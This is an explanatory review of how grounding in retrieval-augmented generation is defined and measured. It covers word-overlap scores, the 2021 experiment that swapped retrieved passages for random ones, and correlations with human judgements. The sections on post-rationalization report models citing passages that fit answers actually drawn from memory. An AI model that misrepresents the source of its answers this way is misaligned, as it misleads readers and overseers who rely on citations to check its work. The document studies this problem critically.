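# Whether generated answers are grounded in their retrieved documents, and how grounding is measured

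## What grounding means and how word overlap measures it

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds documents for a question, and a language model (a program trained to continue text) receives them along with the question and writes an answer. Search engines, company help desks and research assistants use this method. Developers can update the documents without retraining the model, and readers can check an answer against its sources. Checking only helps if the answer depends on the documents, which is generally called grounding. A fluent answer can lack grounding even when the model receives excellent documents.

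Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the method its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each one into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its content. For each question, a retriever turned the question into a vector too and picked the handful of passages whose vectors matched it best. A generator, a language model called BART with about 400 million parameters, then took the question joined to a passage and wrote an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The system blended the predictions from different passages, while many later systems put all the passages into one long input.

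The generator also has a memory, because training stored many facts in its parameters. The finished text doesn't show whether a given word came from the documents or from this memory. On Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google, Lewis and colleagues' system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained it. Some of those answers may have come from partial clues in the documents, but memory must have helped. The same work found more telling evidence in a quiz clue the system wrote that named Hemingway's novels. One document strongly affected the first word of a title but hardly affected the rest. BART on its own, given the words "The Sun", completed the title *The Sun Also Rises* from its parameters.

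The method should produce answers according to P(Y | Q, E), the probability of an answer Y given the question Q and the retrieved evidence E. According to *GRIP* (2026), models in practice often behave closer to P(Y | Q), as if the evidence were absent. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reviews several years of experiments on this and concludes that how and when models use or ignore their context is "still poorly understood". One complication is that conflicts between a passage and what the model learned in training are common in laboratory datasets but rare in passages that a real search returns.

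Models can also depend too much on their passages. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model told to answer only from its passages. Given three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages and a different instruction, it answered 83.7% of questions correctly, about six percentage points more than with passages from an ordinary search. The model depended completely on its passages, which made it less accurate whenever the search failed to find relevant ones.

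### Support, use and correctness

Grounding covers two relations between an answer and the retrieved passages. The passages *support* an answer if they state or imply what it says, wherever the model got it. The model *uses* the passages if different passages would have changed the answer or made it less likely. Correctness is separate from grounding. An answer is correct if it is true and answers the question, whatever the passages say. An answer can have any one of these three properties without the other two.

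| Case | Support | Use | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passages omit a singer's birthplace; the model recalls the right town from training | no | no | yes |
| A passage repeats the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon; the model would have written it anyway | yes | no | no |
| A passage says a library closes at six; the model garbles this into "opens at six" | no | yes | no |
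| A passage gives last year's opening hours, now out of date; the model repeats them | yes | yes | no |
| A passage says Berlin is the capital of Germany; the model would have written so without it | yes | no | yes |
| A passage gives this week's opening hours; the model repeats them | yes | yes | yes |

*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) includes a real example of a model adding a correct fact that its passage did not support. Asked where the band One Direction are from, GPT-3.5 answered London, which was in the passage, and added Mullingar, which is also correct but does not appear there.

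The Berlin case comes from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call the behaviour post-rationalization, in which the model answers from memory and then cites a passage that happens to fit. They define a citation as faithful only if the cited document is among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The text of the answer is identical whether or not the document had that effect, so comparing the answer with its source cannot show whether it did. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

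Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a small open model. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the Ledger article was still there. The citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia material, and for 3% on a set built from web pages. The test shows that citations can follow surface wording, but it doesn't directly show whether the original answer came from the Ledger article or from the model's memory.

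Some methods treat a citation as proof that the model used the cited passage. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, give full credit only when a model answers correctly and cites the lines that hold the evidence, because a correct answer alone could have come from the context or from memory. Their rule catches answers for which the model cannot locate any evidence. But a model can also recall an answer from memory and then find a matching line to cite. Testing whether the model used the passages requires changing them and checking whether the answer changes.

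The vocabulary in this literature is confusing. Many papers use "faithfulness" to mean that the documents support the answer, and some then make claims about whether the model used those documents. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), for example, defines faithfulness as every claim having support in the supplied context, then says this check detects a model that recites a fact from memory. The check does so only if the context lacks the fact. A passage chosen to answer the question will normally contain it, so the recited fact will pass. The paper also gives a misread passage as a case of "faithful but wrong", but a passage doesn't support a misreading of it, so the answer is unfaithful by the paper's own definition.

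Definitions of support also differ. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scored answers with software that counts a claim as faithful unless it contradicts the context. Answers written without context scored higher (0.978) than answers written with retrieved passages (0.893 to 0.902), because there was nothing for them to contradict.

### Counting shared words

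The cheapest measure of grounding is unigram overlap, a unigram being a single word:

$$\text{unigram overlap} = \frac{\text{answer words that also occur in the passages}}{\text{all answer words}}$$

*Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So et al., 2026) traces the idea to a 2018 measure of how much of a news summary comes from the article it summarises. The measure has since gone by several names, including K-Precision, and is still in use. For example, *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim et al., 2026) applies it to a company's internal help assistant.

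Suppose the passage is "The library opens at nine on weekdays and closes at six." One system answers "The library opens at six on weekdays". This scores 7/7 because every word occurs in the passage, but it is false. Another system answers "On Monday you can enter from 9 a.m." This scores 1/8 because "on" is the only word that occurs in the passage, even though the passage fully supports the answer. The formula doesn't account for how words are related, so "six" counts as a match even though it is the closing time. It also can't match "Monday" with "weekdays" or "9" with "nine".

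Small differences in implementation change the score. Kabra and colleagues credit a repeated word only as often as it occurs in the source, so an answer that says "library" three times gets one credit if the passage contains the word once. Kook and colleagues compare the answer with each retrieved document separately and keep the highest score. Pooling all the documents makes matches more likely, because a large enough body of text contains nearly every common word.

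Common words are the main source of inflation in overlap scores. An answer in English will share "the", "at" and "on" with almost any English passage. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, measured this on paragraph-length answers to questions from the online forum Reddit. Of the words in their system's answers, 52.3% occurred in the passages it had retrieved, but 38.8% occurred in paragraphs drawn at random from Wikipedia. The natural correction is to subtract the overlap with random passages, which leaves 13.5 points here, or at least to report it alongside the original score. In the library example, if the random passage is "The river freezes at night on its northern bank", subtracting its overlap lowers the false answer's score from 7/7 to 4/7 and the good paraphrase's score from 1/8 to zero.

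The same precaution applies to any score that counts matches. In one version of their test, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage the model had already cited for another sentence, and the model then cited that passage in 79% to 90% of cases. The rate with nothing planted was 100%, because the test used only passages the model had already cited, so the planted words had not raised it.

Words from the question also inflate the score. A question about a library brings back passages about libraries, and the answer will contain "library" even if the model ignores every passage. Krishna and colleagues therefore also computed a score from nouns, names and numbers alone, crediting only those that occur in the passages but not in the question. By this measure, overlap was 34.4% with retrieved passages and 11.9% with random ones, a proportionally much wider gap than for all words.

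Evidence from Kook and colleagues suggests that overlap in numbers and names distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better than overlap in common words. They studied search agents, models that run several searches before answering, and compared the overlap scores of right and wrong answers. The average gap was 0.145 for numbers, 0.092 for capitalised names, and only 0.010 for common content words. Pairing each answer with documents retrieved for a different question cut the overall gap from 0.080 to 0.025, and using random tokens cut it to 0.002.

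In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) account for the question's influence on each sentence separately. They use a model, called a checker, to judge whether the passages support the sentence, then run it again with the question in place of the passages. If the question alone supports the sentence, as it does for "The song was released." when the question is about a song, they call the sentence vacuous and give it no credit.

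None of this fixes the problem in the library example. If the question was "When does the library open on weekdays?", the false answer keeps one of its three nouns and numbers, "six". A correct answer with "nine" instead would also keep one of three. Longer word sequences distinguish the two answers better. Five of the false answer's six two-word sequences (bigrams) occur in the passage, including "at six", which comes from the closing time, but only two of its five three-word sequences do. The version with "nine" matches on every sequence of either length, while the Monday paraphrase matches on none.

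Matching sequences of words instead of single words catches some rearrangements, but it also lowers the scores of reworded answers more. When Kabra and colleagues prompted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to answer with citations, 88.7% of the single words in its answers occurred in the cited documents, compared with 64.4% of two-word sequences and 32.4% of ten-word sequences. Their own pipeline, which extracts passages word for word and builds its answers from them, reached 97.9% for ten-word sequences. At that length the score mostly measures copying, and Pham and colleagues treat it that way, reporting the share of words inside long verbatim matches separately from support.

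How much rewording a good answer needs depends on the material. *Nash Equilibrium Text* (2026) measured how many of the content words in reference answers, the agreed answers against which researchers compare generated ones, also occurred in the context. The share was at least 97% on two datasets but 49.3% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from biomedical research. An overlap of 50% would be ordinary on PubMedQA but a bad sign on the other two, so comparing raw scores across datasets is risky.

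### Testing a score with Spearman correlation

To find out whether a score is any good, researchers usually compare it with something they trust more, often by Spearman correlation. It runs from -1 to 1 and measures how far two scores rank the same items in the same order. Rank the items by each score, take the difference *d* between the two ranks of each item, and, if there are no ties among *n* items, compute

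$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose word overlap ranks four answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and a human judge ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3. The two ranks for each answer differ by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and Spearman's ρ is 1 - 24/60, or 0.6. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give -1, and unrelated orders give values near 0.

Human judgements are often yes or no, which produces many ties. The usual method gives tied items the average of the ranks they would have filled, then computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. As a result, a score with no ties cannot reach 1 against yes-or-no labels, even if it ranks every "yes" above every "no". With many items, the maximum is √(3*p*(1-*p*)), where *p* is the share of "yes" labels. This is about 0.87 for an even split and about 0.62 if 85% of the labels are "yes", so a correlation of 0.5 is closer to the maximum in the second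 case.

What the score is compared with matters even more. To test whether overlap agrees with human judgements of support, researchers need people to read the answer alongside its passages. To test whether it predicts a good answer, they need a reference answer or a grader, and neither has to involve the passages. Papers often conflate the two tests. Krishna and colleagues found that their system wrote about equally good answers when random documents replaced the retrieved ones. They also report a Spearman correlation of 0.09 between overlap and answer quality, and take it as further evidence that the answers were not grounded. This is weak evidence, because a model could follow its passages closely and still write poor answers if the passages were poor. They also measured quality by word overlap with reference answers, which the same paper shows to be unreliable.

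Overlap predicts correctness very well in another setting, where search agents answer questions about obscure facts. Kook and colleagues found that a right answer had a higher overlap score than a wrong one with probability 0.908, where chance would give 0.5. An agent rarely answers such questions correctly without finding the right documents. Runs with correct answers had retrieved 94% of the documents known to hold the evidence, and runs with wrong answers 31%, so overlap was largely a sign that the search had succeeded. When the researchers used overlap to choose among eight attempts at each question, they got a wrong answer in 26 of the 616 cases where at least one attempt was right. In 24 of those, the chosen attempt had found documents on the right topic and repeated their wording but drawn the wrong conclusion.

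## The 2021 experiment that replaced retrieved documents with random ones

In 2021, Krishna and colleagues set out to build a better question-answering system, and theirs took first place on a public leaderboard for paragraph-length answers. When they replaced the paragraphs it retrieved with random ones from Wikipedia, it wrote answers of about the same quality. The correlation of 0.09 between word overlap and answer quality comes from the same study. Their generator had 486 million parameters, far fewer than current models, so the result of the swap is now mostly of historical interest. Other researchers have since repeated the swap with later models.

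### The questions and the score

The questions came from ELI5, a dataset named after the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations, such as how jellyfish function without brains. Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019), in *ELI5*, collected about 270,000 questions and used the answer with the most votes as the reference answer. These answers average 130 words, and the Reddit users wrote them without a set of documents to work from. Fan and colleagues later searched a large web crawl for documents related to each question and joined the best-matching sentences into a supporting text of about 860 words. They checked 500 examples and judged that 65% of the supporting texts contained the full answer.

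The usual score for such answers is ROUGE-L, which Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004) for judging summaries. Unigram overlap compares an answer with its passages, whereas ROUGE-L, as researchers use it on ELI5, compares an answer with a reference answer. The score depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a generated answer of *n* words and a reference answer of *m* words:

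$$P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference answer is "The library opens at nine on weekdays". The false answer "The library opens at six on weekdays" matches six of the seven words in order and scores 0.86. The good paraphrase "On Monday you can enter from 9 a.m." shares only "on" and scores 0.13. Papers usually report the score multiplied by 100. If a question has several reference answers, as most ELI5 questions do, they use the highest score.

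Fan and colleagues' own results had already suggested that documents might not matter much on this task. A model they trained to answer from the question alone scored 22.7, and one they trained to answer from the question and the supporting text scored 22.8.

### The winning system

Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *KILT*, combined ELI5 with ten other datasets into a benchmark in which every system searches the same copy of Wikipedia. Wikipedia was an awkward fit for ELI5, because Fan and colleagues had tried it first and found that it didn't cover the range of topics. Petroni and colleagues therefore asked crowd workers whether particular passages held enough evidence to answer each question, and kept 1,507 of 3,000 validation questions and 600 of 2,000 test questions. The workers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of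 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Like Lewis and colleagues, Krishna and colleagues built a retriever that matched questions to passages by their vectors. It returned seven Wikipedia paragraphs for each question. Nobody had labelled the right paragraphs for the training questions, so the team trained the retriever on the Reddit answers instead. For each batch of 12,288 question-answer pairs, with vectors **q** for questions and **a** for answers, training reduced the loss below, in which *s* is the weight of a question's own answer among all the answers in the batch:

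$$s_i = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{a}_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{a}_j}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\sum_{i} \log s_i$$

The product **q**·**a** is large when the two vectors point the same way, so the loss falls as each question moves closer to its own answer and further from the answers to other questions. The team expected a retriever trained this way to also find Wikipedia paragraphs that resemble a good answer.

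The generator was a Routing Transformer, a model that can read long inputs with less computation because each token draws only on nearby tokens and a cluster of related ones. They trained it first on about 28,000 books published before 1919 and then on ELI5. In the second stage, it received the seven paragraphs followed by the question and learned to predict the human answer one token at a time. They put the best-ranked paragraph last so that it was closest to the answer.

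On the test questions, the system scored 23.2 on ROUGE-L, compared with 14.1 for RAG, the retrieval-augmented system of Lewis and colleagues, and 17.4 for a version of BART with a separately trained retriever. The leaderboard ranked systems by a combined score, which counts an answer's ROUGE-L if the system ranked an annotated Wikipedia page first and gives zero otherwise. Roy (2021), in *Progress and Challenges in Long-Form Open-Domain Question Answering*, reports a combined score of 2.36, against 1.9 for the previous leader.

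These numbers are tiny because the retriever put an annotated page first for only about 11% of questions. Dividing 2.36 by that share gives an average ROUGE-L of roughly 22 on those questions, slightly below the average for all questions. The combined score is therefore close to the retrieval score multiplied by the writing score. Krishna and colleagues point out that a team could enter a retriever and an unrelated generator and still do well.

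### Swapping the documents

To test whether the generator used its retrieved paragraphs, Krishna and colleagues replaced them with random paragraphs from Wikipedia and changed nothing else. They did this only after training, when the system generated its answers. According to the paper, the generator had been trained on retrieved paragraphs, so it could have learned to use them. Roy's post instead describes the control as fine-tuning with random paragraphs, which would have been a weaker test because a model trained that way would probably learn to ignore them.

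| Answers | ROUGE-L | Words also in the retrieved passages | Nouns, names and numbers in the retrieved passages but not the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written with retrieved passages | 24.42 | 52.3% | 34.4% |
| Written with random passages | 24.20 | 51.2% | 31.7% |
| Human answers | – | 54.1% | 28.8% |

The second row compares the passages with answers the model wrote without seeing them. 51.2% of the words in these answers still occur in the passages, because both are about the same subjects. This makes the second row a much better baseline than the overlap with random paragraphs. With this baseline, the overlap that might have come from the passages falls from 13.5 points to 1.1. For nouns, names and numbers, it falls from 22.5 points to 2.7.

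The model didn't draw on the random paragraphs either. Its answers shared 38.5% of their words with the random paragraphs when it was given those paragraphs, and 38.8% when it was given retrieved ones instead. If the model had based its answers on whatever input it received, the random paragraphs should have made those answers go off topic.

Krishna and colleagues conclude that their system "does not actually *use* the documents that it retrieves", which is slightly too strong. Answers overlapped a little more with the retrieved passages when the model was given them, and this remained true when the team changed how the model selected words. The overlap was also a little higher on questions for which the retriever had found an annotated page. These gaps suggest that the passages had some influence on the wording. The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that the passages had no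 detectable effect on answer quality.

Part of the evidence on quality comes from about 20 volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, who compared pairs of answers without knowing which was which. The team ran the comparison under two settings of nucleus sampling, in which the model picks each token at random from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. A lower *p* gives more predictable text.

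| Which answers the question better? | Retrieved passages | Random passages | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.6 | 40% (78) | 33% (64) | 27% (51) |
| *p* = 0.9 | 31% (52) | 37% (63) | 32% (54) |

Both differences are small enough to arise often by chance, and they point in opposite directions. In total, the answers with retrieved passages received 130 votes and the answers with random ones received 127. With this many votes, a large benefit from retrieval would almost certainly have shown up, but a small one, such as a 55 to 45 preference, could have gone unnoticed.

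There is less evidence on factual correctness. Volunteers gave only 21 ratings of which answer was more factually correct at *p* = 0.6. Ten favoured the answer with retrieved passages, two favoured the other and nine were ties. At *p* = 0.9, 23 favoured the answer with retrieved passages, 29 favoured the other and 30 were ties. Krishna and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the smaller sample, and several volunteers said they didn't know enough about the topics to judge the facts. Retrieved documents might have made the answers more accurate without making them more appealing, and this experiment could easily have missed that.

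Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. If the retrieved passages improved some answers and worsened others, the averages could be about the same as if the passages had no effect. Comparing the two answers to each question would help, but random sampling makes answers differ even when the input is identical. A cleaner test would fix one answer and measure how its probability changes when the passages change.

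### What the correlations add

The correlation of 0.09 between unigram overlap and ROUGE-L covers all questions. It was 0.13 on the roughly 23% of questions for which at least one retrieved document matched the annotations. The paper's appendix gives no separate figure for the questions with incorrect retrievals, so the two groups can't be compared directly. The group with matching documents contains about 350 questions, which is too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.13 from one of 0.09.

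The subset leaves out questions with incorrect documents, but it probably still contains many for which the model had nothing useful to work with. The annotators who labeled documents as correct barely agreed with one another. They also labeled whole Wikipedia pages, while the generator received single paragraphs, which may lack the answer even when they come from the right page. The subset therefore probably doesn't fully answer the objection that a model can follow poor passages closely and still write poor answers.

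Even with perfect labels, the correlation between overlap and quality would be a poor test of whether a model uses its passages. If a model copied its passages word for word in every answer, overlap would always be at or near 100%, and the tiny remaining differences would be unrelated to quality. The correlation would then be close to zero, even though the model depended completely on its passages. The correlation could also be positive for a model that ignores its passages, because it may write its best answers on familiar subjects, where the retriever also finds the closest matches.

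The quality score causes further trouble. Krishna and colleagues tested ROUGE-L by scoring answers that were obviously bad and answers that were obviously good. On the validation questions they found:

| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| A human answer to an unrelated training question | 16.2 |
| BART with a separately trained retriever | 18.5 |
| The question itself, repeated five times | 20.0 |
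| The longest human answer, scored against the other human answers | 21.2 |
| The system of Krishna and colleagues | 24.4 |
| The best-scoring answer to any of the seven most similar training questions | 28.5 |

Repeating the question five times scores higher than two real systems, and the winning system scores higher than the human answers. But when volunteers compared the winning system's answers with the longest human answers, they clearly preferred the human ones, by 68% to 14%, with the rest ties.

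Answer length explains some of this. The system's answers were about 187 tokens long, and keeping only the first tenth of each lowered ROUGE-L from 24.4 to 17.4. Krishna and colleagues suspect that their model had an advantage on the leaderboard because training on whole books taught it to write long, fluent text. When they trained the same generator on a dialogue task with one-sentence replies, it scored below the BART and RAG systems. Researchers still use ROUGE-L, and some now control for length. In *Nash Equilibrium Text*, for example, every model had to write exactly as many tokens as the reference answer.

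A correlation with such a score was likely to be low whether or not the model used its documents. The near-identical ROUGE-L scores in the swap, 24.42 and 24.20, are also weak evidence, because a real improvement might not have changed the score. The swap is still convincing because removing the relevant passages barely changed which of their words appeared in the answers, and people didn't prefer the answers written with those passages.

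### Why the documents made so little difference

Krishna and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the model had already seen versions of most of the questions in training, so it could use answers it had learned instead of the retrieved documents. They used their retriever to find the seven most similar training questions for each of 300 validation questions, and asked three crowd workers to judge each pair. At least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, and all of them had a training question on a similar topic.

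Fan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by choosing validation and test questions with no close neighbour elsewhere in the dataset. They measured closeness by TF-IDF, which counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. This measure misses questions that ask the same thing in different words, such as "How do planes stay up?" and "What keeps an aircraft in the air?"

One answer makes the role of memory fairly clear. When asked about protecting electronics, the system explained how to shield them from solar flares with a Faraday cage. Its passages were random and its first round of training used only books from before 1919, so it had most likely learned this from the Reddit answers in its later training data.

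There is less evidence that these repeated questions explain the whole result. If they did, the system should have written better answers to questions with a paraphrase in training. When human labels were used to sort the questions, its ROUGE-L score was 24.3 on those with a paraphrase and 24.8 on the rest. With an automatic classifier, which found paraphrases for only 43.6% of questions, the scores were 24.6 and 24.2. ROUGE-L may have missed a real difference, and the human labels left fewer than 60 questions in the group without paraphrases. A direct test would repeat the document swap on new questions with no counterpart in training. The problem matters beyond 2021 because ELI5 is still in use. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), for instance, uses 10,444 ELI5 questions for training and 1,056 for testing.

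The second explanation is that the model learned to imitate answers written without the passages. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word of the human answer, and the Reddit users who wrote those answers hadn't read the retrieved passages. Only 28.8% of the nouns, names and numbers in their answers appeared in the passages but not in the question, a smaller share than for the model's own answers. If the passages seldom contain the next word, the model gains little by using them.

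Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each token of a text. Krishna and colleagues report that retrieved passages reduced it from 18.1 to 17.8 on this task, so the model gave each token about 1.7% more probability on average. This is a small sign of use by the strict definition, since the passages changed the model's predictions. But such a small improvement provided only a weak training signal for using them.

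Fan and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. They used the reference answer to find the set of up to ten sentences in each supporting text that scored highest on ROUGE-L. These sentences scored 19.9, less than the 22.7 their model scored with no document. Web pages are not written like Reddit posts, so a model could raise its score more by imitating the forum's style than by choosing the right evidence.

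Both explanations are specific to ELI5, and results on other tasks support that reading. Petroni and colleagues compared BART, answering from memory, with the RAG system built on it, which searched the same Wikipedia for every task. On ELI5, RAG scored 14.1 on ROUGE-L and BART scored 20.6. On Natural Questions, where a correct answer is usually a short phrase from a Wikipedia page, RAG answered 44.4% of questions correctly and BART 21.8%. The drop on ELI5 is hard to interpret because ROUGE-L ranks answers badly there, but the gain on Natural Questions is much too large to dismiss.

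### Answers written from the passage

If the second explanation is right, models should depend more on their passages when the reference answers come from those passages. *CLAPNQ* (Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset of this kind, with 4,946 questions from Natural Questions, about half of them answerable from the passage provided. For each answerable question, an annotator marked the relevant sentences in the passage and wrote a short answer from them, with copying allowed. A second annotator then revised many of the answers.

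The answers average 57 words, about a third of the length of the passage. Rosenthal and colleagues compared the answers with their passages and found a ROUGE-L precision (*P* in the formula) of 94%, so nearly every word of an answer occurs in the passage in the same order. They also compared two people's answers to the same question, and got a ROUGE-L of 0.67 on ClapNQ and 0.16 on ELI5. These figures exaggerate a real difference, because the second ClapNQ annotator saw the first one's answer and could keep most of it, whereas Reddit users can read earlier replies and often try to add something different.

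On ClapNQ, the choice of passages made a large difference. Rosenthal and colleagues trained FLAN-T5-Large on ClapNQ answers, and it scored 57.3 on ROUGE-L when they gave it the passage the annotators had used. When they gave it the top three passages from a search instead, which didn't always include the right one, it scored 42.8. This was a milder change than replacing relevant passages with random ones, yet the score fell by 14.5 points, compared with 0.22 in the ELI5 experiment. Mistral-7B, which they had not trained on ClapNQ, fell from 39.0 to 31.3.

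These drops show that the models' answers depended on the passages, but ROUGE-L is still a doubtful measure of quality. The reference answers are mostly copied text, so copying scores well. Pasting the entire passage as the answer scored 49.5, while GPT-4 scored 35.9 when given the right passage, mainly because its answers were long and used more of its own words.

Rosenthal and colleagues asked people to rate some of the answers from 1 to 4 on how faithful they were to the passages and how appropriate they looked as answers to the question. When the passages came from a search, the trained model scored 3.8 for faithfulness. GPT-3.5 and the human reference answers both scored 3.0, since the search often failed to return the passages that would have supported them. Yet the raters found the trained model's answers the least appropriate of the three, at 3.2, because it had learned to stay close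 to its passages even when they didn't answer the question.

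## Word overlap compared with human judgements of support

How well word overlap agrees with human judgements of support depends heavily on the formula, and an early formula was poorly suited to question answering.

It came from research on chatbots. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, added a search step to dialogue models. In their data, human speakers had based their replies on known pieces of text, so the team could compare a model's reply with the text the human had used. Their score, Knowledge-F1 or K-F1, combines two simpler ones. For an answer *A* and a passage *K*, where |*A* ∩ *K*| is the number of words they share:

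$$\text{K-Precision} = \frac{|A \cap K|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{K-Recall} = \frac{|A \cap K|}{|K|}$$

$$\text{K-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{K-Precision} \cdot \text{K-Recall}}{\text{K-Precision} + \text{K-Recall}}$$

K-Precision is unigram overlap under another name. K-Recall is the share of the passage that the answer repeats.

K-F1 works reasonably well when the two texts have similar lengths, such as a chatbot's reply and the sentence it is based on. In question answering, though, the passage is usually much longer than the answer. Suppose a 10-word answer draws every word from a 100-word passage. Its K-Precision is 1 and its K-Recall is 0.1, so its K-F1 is 0.2/1.1, or 0.18. A 50-word answer with only 30 words from the passage has a K-Precision of 0.6 and a K-Recall of 0.3, which gives a K-F1 of 0.4. The short answer scores less than half as much because it leaves out parts of the passage that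 are irrelevant to the question.

Chiesurin, Dimakopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *The Dangers of trusting Stochastic Parrots*, found that people prefer and trust systems that repeat the user's words. They warned that such a system can seem trustworthy even when its source doesn't support its answer. Repeating the question's words also inflates overlap, so their variant, K-F1++, removes words the answer shares with the question before computing the score. It still penalises short answers.

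Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, argue that K-F1 is the wrong kind of measure for this task because an answer should say only what is in the passage but needn't repeat all of it. They therefore kept K-Precision and dropped K-Recall. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, had already used the K-Precision calculation for dialogue, calling it "lexical precision".

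### Testing the formulas on 544 answers

Adlakha and colleagues tested these scores on answers from four models that are now long outdated: Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. The questions came from three datasets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, which requires combining at least two passages, and TopiOCQA, which consists of conversations. The researchers gave each model the passage known to contain the answer, so a failed search couldn't cause an unsupported answer.

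The researchers sampled 50 questions from each dataset, which gave 600 answers. Two graduate students judged whether the passage supported each answer fully, partially or not at all, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, far above the 0.1 for the workers who labelled ELI5 passages. After the team removed cases in which the passage was irrelevant, 544 answers remained. The annotators judged 85.3% of these fully supported, 9% partially supported and 5.7% unsupported. To compute correlations, the team counted full support as 1 and everything else as 0.

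| Measure | Spearman correlation with human judgements |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.55 |
| K-Precision | 0.50 |
| K-Precision without question words | 0.44 |
| Q² | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.24 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.23 |
| K-F1 without question words | -0.06 |
| K-F1 | -0.10 |
| K-Recall | -0.14 |

Plain word matching agreed with human judgements of support better than Q² or BERTScore did. Q² generates questions about the answer, uses another model to answer them from the passage, and checks whether the results agree with the original answer. BERTScore compares words by their vectors, so it can give credit for synonyms.

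The result for K-F1 is probably slightly negative because K-F1 depends on length. If nearly all of an answer's words occur in the passage, K-F1 rises mainly as the answer gets longer, and a longer answer is more likely to contain unsupported additions.

The correlation of 0.50 understates how well K-Precision separates fully supported answers from the others. Because 85.3% of the labels are positive, a score with no ties could reach a correlation of only about 0.61, and 0.50 is about 0.8 of that maximum. If each fully supported answer is paired with each of the others, this 0.8 is also the share of pairs K-Precision ranked correctly minus the share it ranked wrongly, so it ranked roughly nine in ten pairs correctly.

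GPT-4 gave yes-or-no verdicts, so its correlation would have been 1 if it had matched every human label. The small gap in correlation between GPT-4 and K-Precision therefore doesn't show which better separates supported answers from unsupported ones.

The evidence has two other weaknesses. Only about 80 answers were not fully supported, so the correlations depend on a small group. The answers also came from four models with very different styles. If one model copied more and made fewer unsupported claims, that would raise the overall correlation even if K-Precision were worse at comparing answers from the same model.

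Leaving out question words made K-Precision worse, even though these words inflate overlap. This may be because every model in this test had the correct passage, which would contain many of the question's words whatever the answer said. Leaving them out also makes the score of a short answer less stable. For example, if the question is "When does the library open on weekdays?" and the answer is "The library opens at nine on weekdays", K-Precision is 6/7 when the passage has every word except "nine", which it writes as "9". Without the question words, only "opens at nine" remains and the score falls to 2/3. Leaving out question words might help more when the search returns passages that are on topic but don't contain the answer.

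### Why 0.50 does not contradict 0.09

Krishna and colleagues used the same basic measure, but to predict how closely an answer matched the reference answers from Reddit. They found a correlation of 0.09.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same difference in *KoBLEX*, where people scored answers about Korean law for relevance, correctness and completeness. An existing faithfulness score had a correlation of 0.07 with these ratings, while an F1 score for words shared with the reference answer had a correlation of 0.61. These are Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves instead of their ranks, but the difference is large.

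The passages differed too. Adlakha and colleagues supplied the correct ones, whereas the 2021 system found a matching Wikipedia page for only about 23% of questions. A model that stays close to its passage usually answers well when the passage contains the answer, but it may do better to ignore a passage that doesn't.

Finally, the answers in 2021 were long explanations of about 187 tokens, in which a wrong name or number barely changes the score, whereas many of the questions in the later study ask for a single fact. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) also found that length matters. It scored answers by Llama 3.1 8B on the words or word sequences they shared with reference answers, and these scores correlated strongly with human ratings for short answers but not for long ones. This is only indirect evidence about overlap with passages, because the answers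 were compared with reference answers.

### Which models scored highest

Adlakha and colleagues also used K-Precision to compare the models on thousands of questions. They measured correctness by answer recall, the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the model's answer. If the reference is "London, England", then "One Direction are from London, England" gets full credit under recall but a score of zero under exact match. Across 1,200 answers, recall correlated with human judgements of correctness at 0.60, compared with 0.27 for exact match.

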